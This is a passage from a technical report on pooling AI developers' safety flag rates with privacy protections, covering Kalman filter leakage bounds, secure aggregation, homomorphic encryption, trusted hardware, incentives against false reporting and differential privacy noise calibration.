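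Before any release, the observer's variance is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.78. The Kalman filter settles at a gain of 0.578 and an error variance that is also 0.578. The mutual information is ½ log(2.78/0.578), or 0.785 nats, and adding 1.92 gives a leakage bound of about 2.71. In 95% of steps, therefore, the release raises the density of any value of the secret by a factor of 15 at most. The table compares this with two other gains:

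| Gain | Error variance of the released estimate | Error variance of the observer's best guess | Mutual information (nats) | Required budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.631 | 2.55 |
| 0.578 (Kalman) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.785 | 2.71 |
| 1 (raw measurement) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.665 | 2.59 |

Choosing a worse gain adds little privacy. With a gain of 0.2, the released estimate has twice the error variance of the Kalman estimate, but an observer who knows the gain can remove most of the added variance. The estimate reacts too weakly to changes, so multiplying its deviation from the mean by 1.75 reduces the error variance from 1.15 to 0.79.

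Even this small benefit disappears if the recipient keeps old messages. As the previous section showed, a recipient that knows the gain can calculate each measurement from two successive estimates. It can then run its own Kalman filter on those measurements and reach an error variance of 0.578, whatever non-zero gain the developer used. The theorem matters when a journalist sees one published figure, but it is no reason for a developer to use a worse filter against a fusion node that receives a figure every week.

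### How much error a budget requires

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any release that stays within a budget, under the same condition linking the secret to the release. For a single quantity that is both secret and released, the bound is

error variance ≥ V · exp(q − 2ε)

Here q is the value that a squared standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, q is 3.84, twice the 1.92 from before. The bound holds for every gain and every amount of added noise in the class.

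In the worked case, a budget of 2.2 requires an error variance of at least 1.59, almost three times the Kalman filter's and more than the variance of a single raw measurement, which is 1. The minimum is 0.87 for a budget of 2.5 and 2.37 for a budget of 2.0. At a budget of 1.92 it reaches 2.78, the error variance the observer would have with no release. The useful range of budgets here is therefore only 1.92 to 2.71, and a budget of 3 would require no protection.

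The error variance reaches the bound of exactly 1.59 if the developer adds noise of variance 1.87 to the Kalman estimate and the recipient multiplies the deviation from the mean by 0.54 to allow for the noise. No filter can improve on this when the secret and the useful quantity are the same, because the recipient's gain in accuracy is then the leak.

### Why a drifting flag rate doesn't fit the theorem

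The earlier examples modelled the flag rate as a random walk, which adds a random change each week and has no tendency to return to a mean. This violates the stability condition. The walk's variance grows by Q every week without limit, so it has no long-run distribution to use as the observer's prior. As V grows, ½ log(V/P) also grows without limit, so the leakage has no finite value.

In theory, a small pull towards a long-run mean solves the problem. With Q = 1 and R = 2, the random-walk filter's error variance settles at 1. If the rate instead loses 5% of its deviation from the mean each week, the error variance settles at 0.97, V is 10.3, and the mutual information is 1.18 nats. If it loses 1%, the error variance settles at 0.99, V is 50.3, and the mutual information is 1.96 nats. The calculated leakage is two thirds higher at 1% than at 5%, although the two filters are almost equally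 accurate and a year of weekly data might not be enough to tell which model is right.

It may be better to state what the observer last knew. An observer who saw last week's estimate starts this week with variance 2, so the new estimate reveals ½ log 2, or 0.35 nats. If the observer's last information is a year old, the variance is 53 and the new estimate reveals 1.99 nats. The core of the proof still holds with such a prior, because the Kalman filter has the smallest error every week, whether or not the state has a long-run distribution.

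### When the secret is not a function of the release

The link between accuracy and leakage may also not hold if the secret contains something the released quantity does not. Liu and colleagues simulate a power network in which a source supplies a customer over a line. The operator receives an estimate of the current in the line, and the secret is the customer's consumption. The current depends directly on the voltages at the two ends of the line, so the secret is not a linear function of the released quantity and the theorem doesn't apply.

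The released estimates can still reveal a customer's consumption, because consumption changes the voltage at the customer's end, which changes the current. The researchers set δ to 0.05 and tried privacy budgets of 2, 5, 8, 10 and 20. They chose the gain and the added noise together, using an optimization that guarantees the budget is met but may add more noise than necessary. Estimates of the current became more accurate as the budget grew, approaching the accuracy of the ordinary Kalman filter. Under tight budgets, the joint design was more accurate than a Kalman filter with noise added to its output, but the two performed similarly under loose budgets. The largest budget gives a very weak privacy guarantee, since e²⁰ is almost half a billion.

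In the corresponding model for AI developers, a developer's flag rate is the sum of a shared part and its own offset. Suppose the developer's rate is the secret. If the developer releases its local estimate of that rate, the estimate is itself the leak. If only an estimate of the shared part is released, it leaves out the developer's offset, and the result depends on whose data went into the estimate.

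Suppose each developer's rate has variance 4, half from the shared part and half from the offset, and each measures its rate with variance 1. An outsider sees only an estimate of the shared part, calculated from the average of all the readings. The table gives the mutual information between that estimate and A's secrets:

| Developers in the average | Error variance for the shared part | Information about A's rate (nats) | Information about A's offset (nats) |
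|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.20 | 0.805 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.449 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |

Here accuracy and privacy both improve as more developers join, because the shared part becomes clearer and A's contribution becomes harder to distinguish. The remaining 0.347 nats about A's rate come from the shared part, which affects every developer, and the other developers' data would reveal most of this even if A stayed out. With ten developers, the total is 0.373 nats, and the other nine would reveal 0.280 nats without A.

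The first row applies to anyone who sees A's summary separately. This includes the fusion node in the plain scheme, which therefore gets 0.805 nats about A's rate, however many developers take part. Sending only A's evidence about the shared part, as the earlier section suggested, doesn't reduce this leak, because dividing the summary's second number by its first still gives A's reading z.

### How leakage accumulates

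A weekly feed leaks more than a single release. Saeidian and colleagues prove that if the first release stays within a leakage budget of ε₁, and the second stays within ε₂ for an observer who has already seen the first, the two together stay within ε₁ + ε₂. The combined failure probability is nearly the sum of the two individual ones. This rule is of little use for a year of weekly estimates. With a budget of 2.71 and a failure probability of 5% each week, the total budget would be 141 and the guarantee could fail with probability 93%.

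Liu and colleagues suggest treating several releases as one long release and calculating its leakage directly. The answer depends again on the secret. Suppose a feed begins this week and a recipient can recover every measurement. The table uses the prior variance of 2.78 and the measurement variance of 1 from the worked case:

| Secret | After 1 week (nats) | After 4 weeks (nats) | After 52 weeks (nats) |
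|---|---|---|---|
| The rate in the first week | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| A rate that never changes | 0.66 | 1.25 | 2.49 |
| The whole history of a changing rate | 0.66 | 1.98 | 22.7 |

Later releases reveal little about the first week's rate, because the rate has since changed. If the rate stays constant, each release adds information about it, but less than the one before, since the total after n weeks is ½ log(1 + 2.78n). A constant offset leaks in the same way, so a privacy budget to protect it has to cover every release from the feed.

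Information about the whole history grows steadily. *Derivation of Mutual Information and Linear Minimum Mean-Square Error for Viterbi Decoding* (2024) gives a formula, due to Arimoto, that sums half the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to updated variance over all steps. In the worked case, the predicted variance soon settles at 1.37 and the updated variance at 0.578, so each week adds 0.43 nats.

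A similar result holds for filters that run continuously. *Optimal Sensor Gain Control for Minimum-Information Estimation of Continuous-Time Gauss-Markov Processes* (2021) uses Duncan's theorem, under which the accumulated information equals half the squared filtering error, scaled by the sensor's sensitivity and added up over time. A larger error means more information because a measurement reveals more when the filter is less certain beforehand. A developer whose flag rate is hard to predict therefore leaks more with each report than one whose rate barely moves.

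A budget for single releases can be exceeded if an observer remembers earlier ones. Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a building where three zones report noisy temperatures to a management centre, since exact temperatures could reveal when people open windows or sleep. The zones have budgets of 6, 7 and 8 with a failure probability of 0.001, which require noise with variances of 0.41, 0.04 and 0.0052. An eavesdropper who sees one report from the first zone can reduce the variance of their estimate of its temperature from 0.914 to 0.283, which uses the full budget of 6. By the same formulas, an eavesdropper who runs a Kalman filter on the whole series reaches 0.231, and the required budget rises to 6.10. The excess is small because temperature deviations in the model shrink by a quarter at each step, so old reports soon become irrelevant. The excess would be larger for a flag rate that changes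 slowly.

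## Hiding each developer's contribution inside a total

In the plain scheme, the fusion node sees each developer's summary separately, so adding more developers does not protect A from the node. But in the information form the node only adds, so it needs just the total of the precisions and the total of each precision times its mean. Secure aggregation protocols reveal the sum of several parties' numbers without revealing the individual numbers.

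Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol at Google that computes a total without revealing each contribution, for training a keyboard model on people's phones. Each phone contributes its number of training examples, and that number times its average correction to the model. The server needs only the totals of these two quantities, and it divides the second by the first to get the average correction across all examples. A developer's summary has the same structure, with precision in place of the number of examples.

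### Pairwise masking with three developers

Suppose A, B and C send only their new evidence, (1, 10), (0.5, 6.5) and (0.25, 2.75), and the fusion node holds the prior, (0.25, 3). The protocol works on whole numbers, so each developer multiplies its figures by 100. The second numbers in the pairs become 1,000, 650 and 275. All sums wrap around at 10,000, like a four-digit odometer.

1. Each pair of developers privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 9,999, called a mask. Say A and B draw 4,217, A and C draw 8,054, and B and C draw 2,690.
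2. In each pair, one developer adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it.
3. The node adds up the three messages, and the masks cancel.

| Developer | Figure | Masks | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | + 4,217 + 8,054 | 3,271 |
| B | 650 | − 4,217 + 2,690 | 9,123 |
| C | 275 | − 8,054 − 2,690 | 9,531 |
| Sum | 1,925 | 0 | 1,925 |

Dividing by 100 gives 19.25, and adding the prior's 3 gives 22.25, the same total as before. The precisions go through the same steps with new masks. The node learns nothing from A's message alone, because every value from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely whatever A's figure is.

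Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience*, study a version without a fusion node, in which all participants broadcast to each other. They prove that K participants need at least K − 1 independent random numbers for each number they add up, so three developers could use as few as two independent masks per number. In practice, each pair agrees on a short random seed and expands it into as many masks as it needs. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 users, each sending about a million numbers, their full protocol transfers 1.73 times as much data as sending the numbers unprotected. A developer with 20 flag rates would send only 40 numbers a week, so the amount of data is not an obstacle.

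### Missing and late reports

If C's message never arrives, C's masks don't cancel. A's and B's messages then add up to 2,394, although their figures add up to 1,650. To correct the total, the node needs the two masks that C has in common with A and B. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant split each of its secrets into shares, one for every participant. *LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) works through a case with three users, in which any two shares are enough to rebuild a secret. A and B would send the node their shares of C's secret, and the node would rebuild the masks and remove them.

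If C was only late, the node can use C's masks to unmask the late message and read 275. To prevent this, each developer adds a second, private mask, which it also splits into shares. The other developers help the node rebuild the pairwise masks of a developer that dropped out, or the private mask of one that reported, but never both for the same developer.

A dishonest node could tell A that C had dropped out and tell B that C had reported. Bonawitz and colleagues guard against this by requiring shares from more participants, two thirds if the node might lie and four fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. With three developers, four fifths rounds up to all three, so one missing report would stop the protocol.

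With three developers, the node should probably stop anyway if one hasn't reported. If it releases a total for A and B alone, each can subtract its own figures to get the other's. Releasing a corrected total after C reports would expose C as well, because the difference between the two totals is C's summary.

### Adding encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the Paillier system, anyone can encrypt a number with a public key, and multiplying two of the resulting ciphertexts produces an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. A computer can also compute the encrypted product of an encrypted number and a known one, but not of two encrypted numbers. Developers wouldn't need to agree on masks, and the total wouldn't need repair if a report were missing, but someone would have to hold the decryption key.

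*Multi-Party Dynamic State Estimation that Preserves Data and Model Privacy* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a system for parties that may be competing companies. A cloud server adds up the encrypted estimates, and a separate security module decrypts the total and broadcasts the average. If the server passed on one company's encrypted estimate instead of the total, the module could decrypt it, so the companies have to trust that the operators of the server and the module won't work together.

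The computation takes little time. Emad, Alanwar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Guarantees for Cloud-based State Estimation using Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, tracked a small drone with encrypted Kalman filters. In the version for several organisations, the average running time was 24 milliseconds for a group of sensors, 2.3 for the server and 1.8 for the recipient. *Privacy-Preserving State Estimation in the Presence of Eavesdroppers*, a survey by Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), cites experiments in which estimation took milliseconds with partially homomorphic encryption and hours with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows both addition and multiplication. A delay of hours would be too long for tracking a drone but acceptable for estimating a weekly flag rate.

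Emad and colleagues encrypt the estimates but send the covariance matrices unencrypted, because the server uses the covariances to weight the estimates and Paillier can't multiply an encrypted weight by an encrypted estimate. They argue that covariances alone don't reveal measurements or estimates. That is true for a drone's position, but the variance of a flag rate reveals the sample size and often the traffic.

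The information form avoids this problem. Each developer multiplies its reading by its precision, then encrypts the product and the precision. The server only has to add the encrypted values, and the division happens after decryption. Yan and colleagues credit this additive structure for making an encrypted information filter more efficient than encrypted versions of the standard filter.

Developers shouldn't copy Emad and colleagues' fusion rule either. It gives every group of sensors the whole prior, then adds the precisions of the groups' estimates as if they were independent, which counts the prior once per group. Carlson's sharing factors prevent this double counting.

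Ni and colleagues point out that if someone decrypted a party's information-form message, the precision would show how good that party's data were. In their design, each party weights its data through its gain and sends only an estimate, and the module takes a plain average. For example, if A, B and C start from the prior mean of 12 and use gains of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, their estimates are 9, 12.75 and 11.625. The average is 11.125, the same as the fused estimate, although nobody has sent a precision. The parties choose the gains through a joint optimization that doesn't reveal their noise variances. But they set the gains in advance for constant noise, whereas a developer's sample size may change every week.

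### What the total still tells a participant

Masking and encryption don't hide what a developer can work out from the total. As an earlier section showed, A can subtract the prior and its own evidence from the fused pair and learn that the precision-weighted average of B's and C's measurements is 12.33. But A can't tell whether B measured 13 and C measured 11, as they did, or B measured 11 and C measured 15.

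If C gives A its summary, A can subtract that too and recover B's summary, (0.583, 7.5), exactly. No protocol can prevent this. Zhang and colleagues show that secrecy is impossible with two participants, or with more if all but one collude, so with three developers A needs only C's help. C might even help by accident, for instance by publishing its flag rate and sample size in a safety report.

The table shows how much A learns about B's offset from a total. It assumes that all developers have equal samples, measurement variance 1 and constant offsets with variance 2. It also assumes that A already knows the shared part of the rate, which is the worst case for B.

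| Developers in the total, including A | After 1 week (nats) | After 52 weeks (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With two developers, A sees B's readings directly and can estimate B's offset precisely from a year of them. With three or more, the leak levels off, because repeatedly seeing a total of the same offsets never lets A separate B's from the others. This holds only while the same developers report every week. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Ezzeldin, 2022) reports a similar pattern when many users train a model together. The upper bound on leakage falls linearly with the number of users, and in experiments leakage grows with the number of training rounds.

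Real developers also differ in size. If B samples four times as many conversations as C, and A knows this, A learns 0.45 nats about B's offset in one week from the total for all three, compared with 0.55 nats from B's own reading.

Secure aggregation normally hides each participant's contribution among far more participants than there are frontier AI developers. Bonawitz and colleagues report the overhead for 1,024 and 16,384 users, and some later protocols handle billions of contributions. Only a handful of companies run frontier models, and each knows who the others are. When a group is too small to hide a contribution, adding noise to the total can protect it.

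### Trusted execution environments

Another option is to let a computer process the separate summaries without letting its owner read them. A trusted execution environment encrypts the memory of a running program, so the machine's operator can't inspect or alter it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a report on what is running. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report typically contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the code and a signature from a key that the manufacturer endorses. Developers could compare this hash with that of the published fusion code before uploading their summaries.

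Google uses this hardware to study how people use AI features on their phones. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the process:

1. The phone encrypts a record and attaches a policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use.
2. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives decryption keys only to programs that match the policy.
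3. Those programs combine many records, add noise and release only the totals.

Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. This prevents Google from showing different users different versions. The code is open source, so outsiders can check what the approved programs do.

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system used in Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones. If users opt in, their phones upload some encrypted transcripts. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts the transcripts into topics inside an AMD processor's protected memory, and Google receives only a noisy count for each topic. The published example has a privacy budget of 1 per user. But Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee covers a user only if that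 user's phone uploads once.

The designers wanted the system to handle billions of uploads a day, but running a language model on the records is much slower. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production jobs run only on ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, and that models with more than 20 billion parameters are a challenge.

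A batch of 100,000 is as large as A's weekly sample in the examples, so AI developers could run one shared classifier on their own samples in protected hardware. This would give them a common definition, which their published rates lack. But the classifier would have to be small, and would probably be less accurate than the GPT-5 grader OpenAI uses.

Users of such a system still have to trust that the hardware manufacturer isn't working with the operator, and that nothing leaks through side channels such as the length of encrypted messages, the timing of programs or their patterns of memory access. Cheu and colleagues do not yet protect against these leaks, and Tandon acknowledges in slides that there are known attacks on current hardware. Outsiders also cannot verify that Google deletes the uploaded data on schedule.

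An operator could also learn about a real record by mixing it with fabricated ones. Cheu and colleagues give an example in which the system sets its noise level from the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per record. An attacker mixes Alice's record with 82 fakes in one category and 17 in two. Alice's record is then the 83rd, so the percentile reveals whether she is in one category or two. The system prevents this by adding noise to the percentile as well. Faking AI companies would be harder, but 99 colluding participants would have the same effect as 99 fabricated ones.

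Google's newer design, which Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026, adds encryption that holds even if the hardware fails. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages without ever decrypting individual ones, even in protected memory. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which already includes noise. Attestation shows that the server runs the published code.

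Google plans to use this design for the Android safety classifiers mentioned earlier, which are part of a service called SafetyCore. The phones would send metadata about how well the classifiers work.

*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón et al., 2024) describes a protocol with a similar structure. With a committee of 100 and 100,000 numbers per participant, each participant uploads less than 500 kilobytes, and the server needs about 0.4 seconds of computation per participant. The data stay private as long as most of the committee is honest and doesn't collude with the server. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh et al., 2026) presents a version with a lightweight committee that can have as few as three members, so AI developers could appoint three outside institutes.

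All these Google systems pool data from many devices for one company, which writes the code and receives the results. Rival developers would have to agree on the code, who receives the results, and who runs the machines. Google would be an awkward host because it competes with the others.

### Why a developer might report false numbers

None of these protections checks whether a submitted number is true. Suppose A measures 10 flags per 10,000 but reports 5. The fused total falls from (2, 22.25) to (2, 17.25) and the estimate falls from 11.125 to 8.625, so B and C underestimate the problem. A can add the missing 5 back to the total and still get 11.125.

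*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation as a game. Each player wants an accurate estimate of a shared mean and benefits when its competitors' estimates are wrong. Since players can correct for their own distortions, they gain by distorting more, and the game has no equilibrium in which all distortions stay finite. AI developers may care less about misleading each other, but they have another reason to report low numbers, since a high flag rate looks bad if it gets out.

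The paper's remedy is to fine each player in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average report. The server divides the money among the other players, so honest players expect to pay nothing on balance. With three players, honest reporting is an equilibrium if the constant of proportionality is above one third.

Using this for flag rates has two problems. First, the server has to see each report to calculate the penalty. Protected hardware could calculate it privately, but anyone who saw the payments and the average could work out how far each report was from the average. Second, the penalty also applies to real differences between developers. If three honest developers measure 14, 7 and 9, their penalties before redistribution are in the ratio 16 to 9 to 1. A developer that knows its rate is unusually high would save money by reporting something closer to the average.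 The proof assumes that developers don't base their reports on outside knowledge of the true mean, but they would get such knowledge from earlier totals.

Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without payments, in which the server returns a noisier estimate to players with suspicious reports. They later found an error in the theorem while using a language model to help formalize it. The corrected theorem requires every player to give the pooled estimate at least some weight, because a player that ignored it would lose nothing from the noise and could distort its reports without limit. This requirement could be a problem with a large developer, which gains least from pooling.

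### Catching a false report

Carlson's master filter finds faulty sensors by comparing their local estimates. If the fusion node receives each developer's reading separately, it can compare A's false 5 with the average of B and C, 12.33. If all three measure the same state, the gap is 4.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for A's true reading of 10.

With secure aggregation, the node receives only the combined reading, which is 8.1 against a prediction of 12. The gap of 1.8 standard deviations is too small for an alarm and doesn't show which developer caused it. B can learn more by subtracting its own reading from the total. The others appear to average 6.2, which is 4.1 standard deviations below B's 13. But B can't tell whether A or C is responsible, or whether its own classifier is at fault.

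Protected hardware could detect faults by comparing the separate readings and releasing only an alarm, without showing the readings to the fusion node. But even with full access to the readings, the comparison can miss under-reporting. If the developers' offsets have a variance of 12, as in the earlier example with rates of 14, 7 and 9, the gap between 5 and 12.33 is only 1.6 standard deviations. A developer that has always halved its flag rate would look like one with a less sensitive classifier. And if A knows the alarm goes off at three standard deviations, it can report 7.8 instead of 10 and stay just below the threshold.

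A range proof lets a developer prove that a hidden number lies within agreed limits without revealing the number. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation, so that dishonest participants can affect the total only by submitting false values within the limits.

This prevents the worst distortions. Without a limit on precision, A could claim a precision of 10 for its false reading and pull the fused estimate down to 5.7. But if the rules fix A's precision at 1 and allow any rate from 0 to 50, A's false 5 and its true 10 both pass the check, and A can still move the fused estimate anywhere between 6.1 and 31.1. Narrower limits would reduce the damage but might exclude a real spike, which the pool is meant to detect.

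Armadillo also assumes that dishonest and missing participants together make up less than a third of the group, so a group of three developers can have none and a group of four can have only one.

### What attested code cannot verify

Developers could go further and produce the counts in protected hardware. An attested program would read A's sampled conversations, run the agreed classifier and encrypt the result for the fusion node. A could not change a count of 10 to 5 after the classifier had run, and the other developers would know which version of the classifier A used.

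But the attestation covers only the program and its output. It doesn't show that the conversations are real or that they are a random sample of A's traffic. A could remove the worst ones before they reached the program, add thousands of harmless ones, or leave out a product where abuse is common. Google's system has the same limitation, since the server can't check what a phone uploads against what happened on the phone.

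To close this gap with hardware, A would have to record every conversation in a protected environment as its model answers, and prove that no other servers handle traffic. That would mean attesting the whole service instead of one small program. The alternative is to let someone outside the company compare the submitted counts with the raw logs, which is the access the pooling scheme was meant to avoid.

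## Adding noise to protect users and developers

Secure aggregation hides the separate summaries but reveals an exact total. A participant who knows most of the data behind that total can still work out the rest. Random noise prevents this, and differential privacy gives a rule for how much to add. For a flag count from 100,000 conversations, protecting one conversation takes negligible noise, but hiding a developer's own flag rate takes enough to obscure the count.

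### The guarantee and the protected unit

Differential privacy compares what a randomized procedure M would release from two datasets, d and d′, that differ in one protected unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much the unit's data can change the probability of any output. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the data can change that probability by a factor of at most about 2.7. A small positive δ allows rare outputs to exceed that limit. *Differentially Private Filtering* (Le Ny and Pappas, 2012) gives 0.1, ln 2 and ln 3 as typical values of ε.

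In an earlier example, an observer knew every verdict but one, and the exact count raised the probability that the classifier had flagged the remaining conversation from 0.001 to 1. With noise added at ε = 1, that probability could rise only to 0.0027, whatever else the observer knows.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify whether the protected unit is a conversation, a user or a developer, and a value of ε means little without that choice. If the unit is a conversation and ε is 1, a user with 20 conversations has a guarantee of only ε = 20, which is very weak.

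The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one unit can change the released number. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b) and variance 2b², where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting the count by the full sensitivity then changes the probability density of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

### How much noise a flag count needs

Suppose developer A releases a count every day, and today its classifier flagged 100 of 100,000 conversations. The sampling variance is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 100, so chance alone moves the count by about 10 flags. With ε = 1, the Laplace noise for three kinds of protection is:

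- **One conversation.** It can change the count by 1, so b is 1 and the variance is 2 × 1², or 2.
- **One user with up to 20 conversations that day.** The count can change by 20, so the variance is 2 × 20², or 800.
- **A change of 50 flags in A's own count.** The variance is 2 × 50², or 5,000.

Protecting a user who may appear every day for a year is harder, because 365 releases all depend on that user. Under sequential composition, the budgets of successive releases add up, so the baseline method in *Adaptively Sharing Real-Time Aggregate with Differential Privacy* (Fan and Xiong, 2012) gives each release an equal share of the total, here 1/365. If the user adds at most one flag a day, b is 365 and the noise has a standard deviation of 516 flags.

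Gaussian noise is cheaper here because it depends on the square root of the summed squares of the user's daily effects, which is √365, or 19.1. Le Ny and Pappas prove that the following standard deviation is enough:

σ = sensitivity × (K + √(K² + 2ε)) / (2ε)

K is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. If δ is one in a million, K is 4.75. With ε = 1, the multiplier is 4.86, so σ is 4.86 × 19.1, or about 93 flags, and the variance is about 8,600.

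The last column of the table shows how useful A's report is to a Kalman filter. It gives the variance of the estimated flag rate per 10,000 after the filter combines the report with a prediction of variance 4.

| What the noise protects | Noise variance | Total variance of the count | Variance of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.80 |
| One conversation | 2 | 102 | 0.81 |
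| One user's 20 conversations in a day | 800 | 900 | 2.77 |
| A 50-flag change in A's count for one day | 5,000 | 5,100 | 3.71 |
| One user's daily flag for a year | 8,600 | 8,700 | 3.82 |

Protecting single conversations takes very little noise at this scale. The noise needed doesn't grow over time, because each conversation appears in only one day's count. Random sampling strengthens the protection, as long as A keeps secret which conversations it sampled. If A includes each conversation with probability q, the privacy budget shrinks from ε to log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With a 1% sample, a budget of 1 becomes 0.017.

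There are two exceptions. First, if A reports 20 categories and one conversation could raise all 20 counts, each count needs noise of variance 800. Second, when failures are rare, the noise can be larger than the chance variation in the counts. This would happen with noise of variance 2 on each count in the earlier example, where three developers had 0, 2 and 1 cases.

The most effective way to reduce the noise needed to protect users is to limit how much each one can contribute. Suppose A releases a weekly count from 100,000 conversations and counts at most one flag per user per week. The sensitivity over a year is then √52, and the noise has a standard deviation of 35 flags instead of 93. This noise is still larger than the sampling error of 10, and A would no longer see how many times a prolific attacker tried.

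Hiding the developer's rate takes much more noise. Noise of variance 5,000 removes 98% of the precision of A's report and hides a 50-flag difference for only one day. If A's count is 50 flags higher than expected every day, a recipient can average out the noise. With a drift variance of 1 per week, the recipient's Kalman filter settles at an error of about 1.6 flags per 10,000, small enough to tell a rate of 10 from one of 15. To hide the difference for a year with the same total privacy budget and a δ of one in a million, A would need to add noise of about 4,600 flags (50 × 93) to a daily count of 100.

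### Why the sample size needs noise too

Adding noise only to the flags leaves the sample size exposed. In the earlier deletion example, the sample size alone revealed that a user had 12 conversations in the sample.

Hiding a user's contribution to the sample size takes only a small part of the budget. Suppose A wants to protect a user with 20 conversations, and uses 0.9 of its budget on the flags and 0.1 on the sample size. The noise on the flags then has a variance of 988, compared with 800 if the whole budget went to the flags. The noise on the sample size has a standard deviation of 283 conversations, an error of only 0.3%.

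The fixed sample size from the earlier section hides A's traffic volume better than noise does. To hide a 20% change in the sample size, A would need noise of about 28,000 conversations, even if it spent the full budget of 1 on this number.

Even with a fixed sample, the precision can reveal A's flag count if A adds noise to the flag rate but calculates the measurement variance R from the true count. R is 0.999 for 100 flags and 1.009 for 101. A should calculate R from the last fused rate or the noisy count, then add the variance of the privacy noise. That variance doesn't need to be secret, and the fusion node needs it to weight A's report correctly.

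### Noise before or after the filter

*Differentially Private Kalman Filtering* (Le Ny and Pappas, 2012) compares adding noise before the Kalman filter with adding it after. With input noise, participants add noise to their own measurements, so they don't have to trust the server that runs the filter. With output noise, the server filters the exact measurements and adds noise once to the result.

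The amount of noise to add to the filter's output depends on the sensitivity, which is how much one participant can change the whole series of estimates. Sensitivity depends on the filter's largest gain over all patterns of input, so a filter that reacts strongly to some pattern in one participant's data needs more noise.

Which method is more accurate depends on the number of participants and the amount of smoothing. Le Ny and Pappas give the example of a server that adds up n participants' inputs and averages the total over the last l periods. Input noise accumulates over the participants but averages out over time, so its variance in the result is proportional to n/l. Output noise is added once, and its variance doesn't depend on n or l, so output noise is better when n is greater than l. For a Kalman filter with a gain of one half, smoothing reduces the variance of input noise to a third,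 so output noise would be better with more than three developers.

Their main example is a traffic service that estimates the average speed of 200 vehicles from satellite positions sent every second. The guarantee covers differences of up to 100 metres in one vehicle's trajectory, with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.05. If each vehicle adds noise to every position before filtering, their formula requires a standard deviation of 176 metres.

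| Design | Typical error of the average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| Input noise, ordinary Kalman filter | 26 |
| Input noise, filter that allows for the noise | 0.31 |
| Output noise, ordinary Kalman filter | 2.41 |
| Output noise, filter redesigned to be less sensitive | 2.31 |

The ordinary filter fails with input noise because it is tuned for positions accurate to about a metre. When it is tuned to the true size of the noise, it averages over a much longer period and becomes the most accurate of the four. But it then takes more than a minute to correct a wrong initial speed, and Le Ny and Pappas warn that this could make it impractical when traffic changes abruptly. A monitoring system that has to detect a new jailbreak would have the same problem.

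Later work helps designers choose the budget. Yazdani and Hale (2019), in *Error Bounds and Guidelines for Privacy Calibration in Differentially Private Kalman Filtering*, derive limits on the filter's error when participants add noise to their measurements. For a single drifting rate with drift variance Q and total measurement noise V, their result becomes

Q + VQ/(V + Q) ≤ prediction variance ≤ Q + V

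A developer can choose the largest error it would tolerate and work backwards to the noise and the privacy budget. The upper limit on the error is conservative, though. If Q is 1 and the prediction variance must stay below 5, the limit allows noise of variance 4, while the exact formula for a single rate allows 20. The limits are more useful for states with several linked parts, which have no such simple formula.

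Guo and colleagues apply input noise to distributed fusion. Each local filter adds noise to the estimate it sends but uses the exact estimate for its own next prediction. An optimization minimizes the total noise, putting less of it where the state is already uncertain. The fusion centre combines the noisy estimates by covariance intersection.

In a simulation of two sensors tracking a moving object, with ε and δ both set to 0.001, the fused estimate had a mean squared error of 26.12 when the sensors were weighted equally. The error fell to 16.86 when the centre also sent the fused estimate back to the local filters, which adopted it if it was more accurate than their own. Raising the weight on the more accurate sensor to 0.6 reduced the error to 24.67 without this feedback and 11.85 with it.

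The method protects only the latest outside influence on the state, such as a building's current occupancy. Guo and colleagues leave protecting a longer sequence of influences to future work. A developer that wanted to hide a month of high flag rates would need the whole sequence protected.

### Filtering noisy counts

Once a count is differentially private, further calculations can't weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data again. Le Ny and Pappas prove this property, called resilience to post-processing. A fusion node can therefore filter, combine and publish noisy counts without using more of the privacy budget.

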